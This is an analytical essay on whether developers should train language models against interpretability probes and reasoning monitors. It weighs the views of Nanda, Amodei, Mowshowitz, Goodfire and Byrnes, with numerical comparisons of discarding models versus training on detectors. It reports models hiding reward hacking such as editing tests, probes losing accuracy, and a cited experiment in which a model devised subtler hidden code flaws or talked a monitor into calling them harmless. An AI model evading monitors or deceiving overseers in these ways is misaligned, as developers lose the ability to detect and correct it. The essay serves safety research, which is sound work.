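These policies do not keep all human preferences out of the reasoning. Early in its training, Mythos Preview learned to imitate transcripts from older Claude models, which had learned from still older ones. Anthropic acknowledges that some models at the start of this chain had incentives to minimise harmful content in their reasoning. DeepSeek-R1's reward for keeping to one language also applied directly to its written reasoning, though it didn't target signs of bad intent.

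### Bad intentions and valid steps

Baker and colleagues described their penalty as a form of process supervision, which earlier researchers had generally considered safer than outcome supervision. Their results complicate that view but may not apply to rewards for valid mathematical steps.

A mathematical step such as 3 × 2 = 6 has value in itself. A judge can check it on the page, and a model that leaves it out earns no credit for it. A statement such as "I will edit the tests" is useful mainly as a sign of what the model is about to do. If training penalises the statement, the model can leave it out and still edit the tests, and the developer loses the warning. A penalty on a probe's reading can fail in the same way, by lowering the reading without reducing the hacking.

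Rewards for valid steps can also fail. For example, a model may add correct but pointless calculations, or write a sound derivation for an answer it reached another way, but the judge can still determine whether each written step is correct. By contrast, when a monitor finds no statement of bad intent, the reasoning alone doesn't show whether the model had no such intent or didn't mention it.

Baker and colleagues suggested applying process supervision to only part of the reasoning. DeepSeek did something similar by grading finished proofs, although rewarding rigorous proofs could still change the reasoning that preceded them, because the same weights produce both.

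## Arguments for and against training on interpretability readings

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic try not to base rewards on a model's written reasoning, so that they can still learn something from reading it. Researchers disagree about whether readings of activations need the same protection. The dispute grew in February 2026, when Goodfire published a plan to steer training with its interpretability tools.

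### Keeping a test out of training

The held-out test argument is that interpretability readings should be kept out of training so that they can be used to check the model. Machine learning researchers normally keep a test set out of training, because a network trained on the test examples may score well only by memorising them. Dario Amodei (2025), in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, applied this rule to the inspection of activations. Training may teach a model to appear to share its developers' aims when it does not. Inspecting its activations could reveal the difference, but only if training has not already optimised whatever the inspection measures.

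Amodei, who heads Anthropic, concluded that developers should be very hesitant to train production models on interpretability outputs. He also concluded that they should avoid consulting the interpretability test too often during one training run, because each change they make in response leaks a little information about the test into training. Information leaks much more slowly this way than through direct training on the outputs.

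In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warned that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. He concluded that "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), turned this into a rule. Developers who inspect how a model produces its output should train only on the output, because training on the method or the inspection teaches the model to defeat the inspection. He extended the rule to indirect pressure, including any use of a monitor's findings that affects a model. Taken literally, this would make the inspection almost useless, since developers could not use it to fix the faults they found. Amodei's advice to limit such uses is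 easier to follow.

One reply is that training only on outputs can also make probes unreliable. Rewards on outputs can affect a model's written reasoning, as *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* also describes, and its activations. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) cites an experiment by Taufeeque and colleagues in which models learned to cheat on programming tasks without any penalty from a probe. The AUC of general deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66. A new probe trained on the same task still detected the cheating perfectly, so the information was still in the activations. Leaving a probe out of training therefore removes one cause of failure, but developers still have to check that the probe works on the finished model.

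### Why treat activations differently from behaviour?

In February 2026, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, responded to the critics by arguing that all training optimises some measurable proxy for good behaviour. Developers accept this for outputs but not for written reasoning, and Nanda saw no fundamental reason to forbid it for activations. Whether it does more harm than good is an unsettled empirical question. Training on activations might also help with goals that are hard to specify from outputs, such as getting a model to do the right thing for the right reason rather than only because it detected that it was being observed.

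*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes Bronson Schoen's reply that activations differ because they come earlier in the causal chain. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the written reasoning, and then the activations that produced it. If a developer trains on activations and the bad signs disappear, there may be nothing earlier to check.

Nanda answered that "model internals" covers many techniques, which don't necessarily fail together. If training defeats linear probes, more complex probes may still work, and so may activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Schoen's objection is therefore strongest if one change in the activations defeats all these tools.

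Nanda worried about one design, in which developers retrain the probe during training, for example every 100 steps. A model can evade a fixed probe by moving a concept to another direction in its activations, where a new probe can probably find it after training. If the probe keeps following the concept, training may instead favour representations that no probe of that kind can read easily. Nanda expected retraining to make the method more effective, which would give developers a reason to use the version more likely to damage their other interpretability tools. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, Taufeeque and colleagues found that periodic retraining made little difference to how often models became honest. That result concerns the benefit Nanda expected and does not settle whether retraining would damage those other tools.

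The risk also depends on what else the model could learn. The probe has to be very robust if the model can only do well by defeating it, but if there is an acceptable alternative, defeating the probe only has to be harder than learning that alternative. This fits the earlier finding that easier programming problems reduced reward hacking.

Nanda also questioned whether interpretability is good enough to serve as a test. Nanda did not yet trust any lie detector based on activations, and regarded Anthropic's use of interpretability in its reports on new models as experimental. If current tools provide little assurance, developers lose less if training damages them. But a reading too unreliable for a final test is also a doubtful basis for training, unless its errors matter less during training.

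### Choosing what a model learns from an example

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) aims to let developers see what a model is about to learn from each training example and choose among the changes. This goes further than adding a probe's score to the reward.

Suppose a training text solves a simple mathematics problem in the style of a pirate. Training on many such texts improves the model's mathematics but also teaches it to talk like a pirate. Goodfire separates these effects with a sparse autoencoder, which gives each feature i a direction vᵢ and, at each token, a strength aᵢ. If g is the gradient with respect to the activations at that token, the feature's share in the update is

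average over tokens of aᵢ(g · vᵢ).

A developer, or a language model following written principles, can then use labels on the features to choose to keep the mathematics and reject the pirate speech. A comment such as "stop talking like a pirate" could therefore guide an update much more precisely than a single reward number.

Goodfire says that deleting a feature's direction from the gradient, the obvious way to reject the feature, eventually fails. If the training text is in pirate speech, for example, training still pushes the model toward pirate speech, and the model finds another way to represent it. The company therefore looks for methods that avoid "fighting backprop", or opposing what the training data pushes the model to learn. It cites concept ablation fine-tuning as one inspiration and its own work on hallucinations as an early demonstration.

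A participant in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026), a forum discussion, objected that choosing among components is safe only if developers can identify and correctly interpret all of them. Otherwise, the training pressure shifts to the parts they do not understand. Those parts may be large. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. On those figures, the known features would be about 3 per cent of the total. Goodfire can answer that a method need not account for every concept if the unwanted behaviour does not return in practice, but each successful experiment supports this only for the behaviour and amount of training it tested.

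Goodfire accepts that the held-out test argument identifies a real problem, and suggests training with one set of tools and testing with another. Tools used in training must need little compute because they run constantly, so sparse autoencoders would suit that role. A test before release can be much slower and more thorough, and could use activation oracles or AI agents that investigate the model for a long time. Goodfire acknowledges that the most successful current tools share an assumption about how models represent concepts, which limits how independent the two sets can be. It describes all solutions to the problem as hypothetical and says they need extensive testing before anyone uses them to train one of the most capable models.

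### How much of the reward goes to evasion

Yudkowsky argues that training against a detector produces both real improvement and evasion, but does not specify their proportion. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (March 2026) uses this proportion to argue for training on probes. Reinforcement learning selects among behaviours that a model already shows. Suppose that real differences in reward hacking explain 99 per cent of the variation in a probe's score, and changes that fool the probe explain 1 per cent. If both are equally easy to learn, a reward based on the score will reduce hacking much faster than it teaches evasion.

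This works best at the start of training, before hacks that the probe misses have spread. The March post also concedes that the argument probably fails if a superintelligent model is actively working out how to defeat the probe. For less capable models, it compares the task to beating a lie detector that reads your brain, is right 99.9 per cent of the time and responds even to lies you barely notice yourself. The post ranks four designs from least to most promising: passing gradients through the probe, using the probe's score as a reward, reading a frozen copy, and Steven Byrnes's proposal to keep the part that the probe reads separate from the part that the reward changes.

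### Keeping the reward away from what it reads

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz that straightforward training of language models on interpretability readings is almost certainly a very bad idea. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Byrnes looks to the human brain for a different arrangement. People can feel distress because they believe that a friend they can't see is suffering. Byrnes infers that some reward in the brain responds to a belief, which is part of a learned model of the world.

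In Byrnes's simplified account, the brain stores and updates beliefs and desires separately. Beliefs change when they predict the senses badly. Desires assign a score to each thought or plan, and they change in response to reward. If b is the set of activations representing a plan, the score could be

score = d · b,

where the weights d represent desires. A reading of b contributes to the reward, and the reward changes d. Only prediction errors change the weights that produce b. The reward therefore gives the system no direct reason to represent a friend's suffering in a form that the reading would miss.

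Byrnes first wrote that this arrangement creates no gradient that directly undermines the reading. Byrnes corrected this on 13 February 2026, in the footnote mentioned earlier, because the reward can still reinforce an evasive plan that the system happens to try. Byrnes still considers the design more promising than the usual one, because the reward cannot directly create an evasive plan among the beliefs.

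The harder problem is building such a system. Language models do not have separate stores for beliefs and desires, which Byrnes calls a huge difference from brains. One commenter suggested gradient routing, which lets a given training signal change only chosen weights, but did not know whether a language model has weights responsible for desires alone, or how to create them without making the model less capable. The human example is not entirely reassuring either, because, as Byrnes points out, people can learn to direct their attention away from whatever triggers an unpleasant social reaction while still fully understanding the situation.

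### Discarding faulty models or training on the detector

A developer who finds a fault can also discard the model and train another. Matt MacDermott compared this option with training the model to pass the test that found the fault in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (2025). If only 10 of every 100 candidate models are sound, and a test passes 90 per cent of the sound ones and fails 90 per cent of the faulty ones, then 9 sound and 9 faulty models pass. A developer who discards every model that fails therefore ends up with a sound one half of the time. If the developer adds the test to the loss instead, and faulty models can easily learn to pass it, the chance of a sound model probably stays near 10 per cent.

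A comment on the March post gives a general formula. If a share c of candidates is faulty and caught, and a share u is faulty and missed, then discarding the caught ones leaves a faulty share of

u / (1 − c).

In a more hopeful example with invented numbers, 60 of 100 candidate models are sound, 30 are faulty and caught by the detector, and 10 are faulty and missed. Discarding the 30 leaves 70 models, of which 10, or about 14 per cent, are faulty. Training on the detector is better only if it leaves a smaller share of faulty models. The table assumes that training affects only the 30 models the detector would have caught, and that any models it fails to make sound learn to evade the detector.

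| What happens to the 30 caught models | Sound models | Faulty models that pass | Faulty share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer discards them | 60 | 10 | 14.3 |
| Training makes all 30 sound | 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Training makes 26 sound | 86 | 14 | 14 |
| Training makes 15 sound | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| Training makes none sound | 60 | 40 | 40 |

Training therefore has to repair at least 26 of the 30. The threshold is high because discarding a caught model removes it completely, while a failed repair leaves a faulty model that the detector can no longer catch.

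The comparison assumes that each model is either sound or faulty, that the detector never rejects a sound one, and that the developer can draw new candidates independently from the same mixture. The March post's author objected to the first assumption because a real model behaves well in some situations and badly in others, so what matters is how much training changes these tendencies. Training could be worthwhile if it greatly reduced a model's bad behaviour, even if it did not eliminate it.

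*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* (2025), a reply to MacDermott, challenges the assumption that training leaves the rest of the mixture alone. It uses the rule

odds after the test = odds before the test × (pass rate of sound models / pass rate of faulty models).

In the invented example, the odds that a model is sound start at 60 to 40. All the sound models pass the test and a quarter of the faulty ones do, so passing multiplies the odds by 4, to 6 to 1. If training on the test makes it worthless, the multiplier falls to 1, and training would have to raise the odds above 6 to 1 by itself to give a better result. According to the reply, this could happen if a model forms lasting values early in training, while it is still too weak to fake good ones. Pressure from the test at that stage might produce many more sound models, although the test would be useless by the end.

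Discarding models also costs money. On average, a developer needs about 1.4 candidates to find one that passes in the invented example, and 5.6 in MacDermott's. At the reply's illustrative figure of $10 billion per training run, 5.6 candidates would cost about $56 billion. A developer who can afford only one or two runs may have to accept a model that failed.

Successive candidates are also unlikely to be independent, because the same people train them on similar data with similar methods. In the extreme case, either all candidates would succeed or all would fail, and the chance that all fail would be 30 per cent however many the developer trains. Yudkowsky made the related point in *AGI Ruin* that knowing one system is planning harm does not tell anyone how to build a more powerful system that isn't.

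### Which readings to hold back

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, from April 2026, proposes training on some measures of good behaviour and reserving others for evaluation. How well this works depends on whether the measures fail independently, as the invented example shows. Suppose training on the first detector repairs 15 of the 30 faulty models it caught, leaving 25 faulty models in total. If a second, independent detector catches three quarters of these and they are discarded, about 6 remain alongside 75 sound models, a faulty share of 7.7 per cent. This is lower than the share left by discarding models with the first detector alone, although using both detectors to discard models would leave only 4 per cent. If the second detector has the same blind spots as the first, it catches none of the 25, and the share stays at 25 per cent.

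The April post expresses the hope that training against several different monitors at once will make honest behaviour easier to learn than evasion. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert hidden flaws into code. When training penalised the model for being caught by a monitor that read only the code, the model used its reasoning to devise subtler flaws. When the monitor also read the reasoning, the model used its reasoning to persuade the monitor that the flaws were harmless. When the model was trained against both monitors together, reasoning did not help it insert more flaws undetected. This supports the idea for one older model, which may have failed because it was not capable enough.

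The post also recommends responses that give a model less reason to hide. A developer could describe a fault in words, derive a general principle from it and train the model to follow the principle, instead of penalising each flagged attempt. If a developer catches a model scheming against it, the post advises against deploying the model.

Daniel Kokotajlo, whom the April post quotes, saw the danger in combining process-based and outcome-based feedback. In his view, process-based feedback alone is probably fairly safe but produces less capable models, while outcome-based feedback alone encourages reward hacking that remains visible in the written reasoning. When developers combine the two, the outcome reward encourages the hack and the process reward encourages the model to hide it. However, the post also cites work by Kaufmann and colleagues in which rewards on written reasoning reduced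 monitorability only when they conflicted with the rewards on outputs.

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* appeared in July 2026, after Goodfire announced a platform that let others use its hallucination method. The post would allow developers to train on activations, provided they keep some measures that are uncorrelated with the ones they train on. It distinguishes between measures that share blind spots from the start and measures that become less accurate together when developers train on one of them. Testing the original model can reveal only shared blind spots, so a developer would also have to train on one measure and check whether the others become less accurate.

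The post argues that probes are safer to train on than monitors of written reasoning, because developers can reserve probes from other layers or build new ones later, whereas a monitor that reads only text cannot find reasoning that has moved into the activations. It also notes that Taufeeque and colleagues, whose tasks had an honest solution available, could usually obtain honest models by strengthening both the probe's penalty and the penalty for drifting from the original model. Gupta and Jenner, by contrast, rewarded models for harmful text that a probe missed, so honesty could not earn the reward. About 30 per cent of the evasion came from changes in the activations rather than the text. The July post accepts that probe penalties might produce similar evasion on tasks where honest solutions are hard to find.

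### Facts, incentives and deployment

Experiments could settle some of these disagreements, at least for particular models. They could show how quickly evasion grows compared with real improvement, whether training against one reading damages others, and whether retrained probes lead to activations that are harder to read. Nanda and the critics could agree on how to measure these and still expect different results.

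People also disagree about what companies will do with the results. Mowshowitz warned that training on a monitor makes a model look better in the short term, while much of the later harm falls on other people. Schoen expected developers to adopt any useful method unless someone had already shown that it hides misbehaviour, and thought the burden of proof should be reversed. Nanda replied that outside researchers could easily test for this, but conceded that they might also have to show that the method had failed at its purpose or broken an important tool.

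The debate over incentives also concerned Goodfire's potential customers. In *TheManxLoiner's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the company's $150 million funding round, a critic suspected that leading AI developers would become its main customers or eventually buy it. Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, thought such customers highly unlikely, because they would demand exclusive deals and could easily build the technology themselves. But he declined to promise never to sell to them, saying Goodfire might want to offer them monitoring tools or a training method that had passed strict tests. Experiments on probes cannot show whether Goodfire would keep to those limits under commercial pressure.

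People disagree less about research on these methods than the phrase "most forbidden technique" suggests. Nanda defended the research and did not expect frontier developers to adopt the methods soon, because changing their training systems would be difficult. McGrath would endorse using them in a frontier run only if there were a strong way to separate training from testing. After reading McGrath's position, the critic in the same thread supported research on the question, though not necessarily by Goodfire. Amodei's warning also concerned production models. People still disagree about whether publishing a method that works in small experiments would lead companies to use it before anyone had a reliable held-out test.
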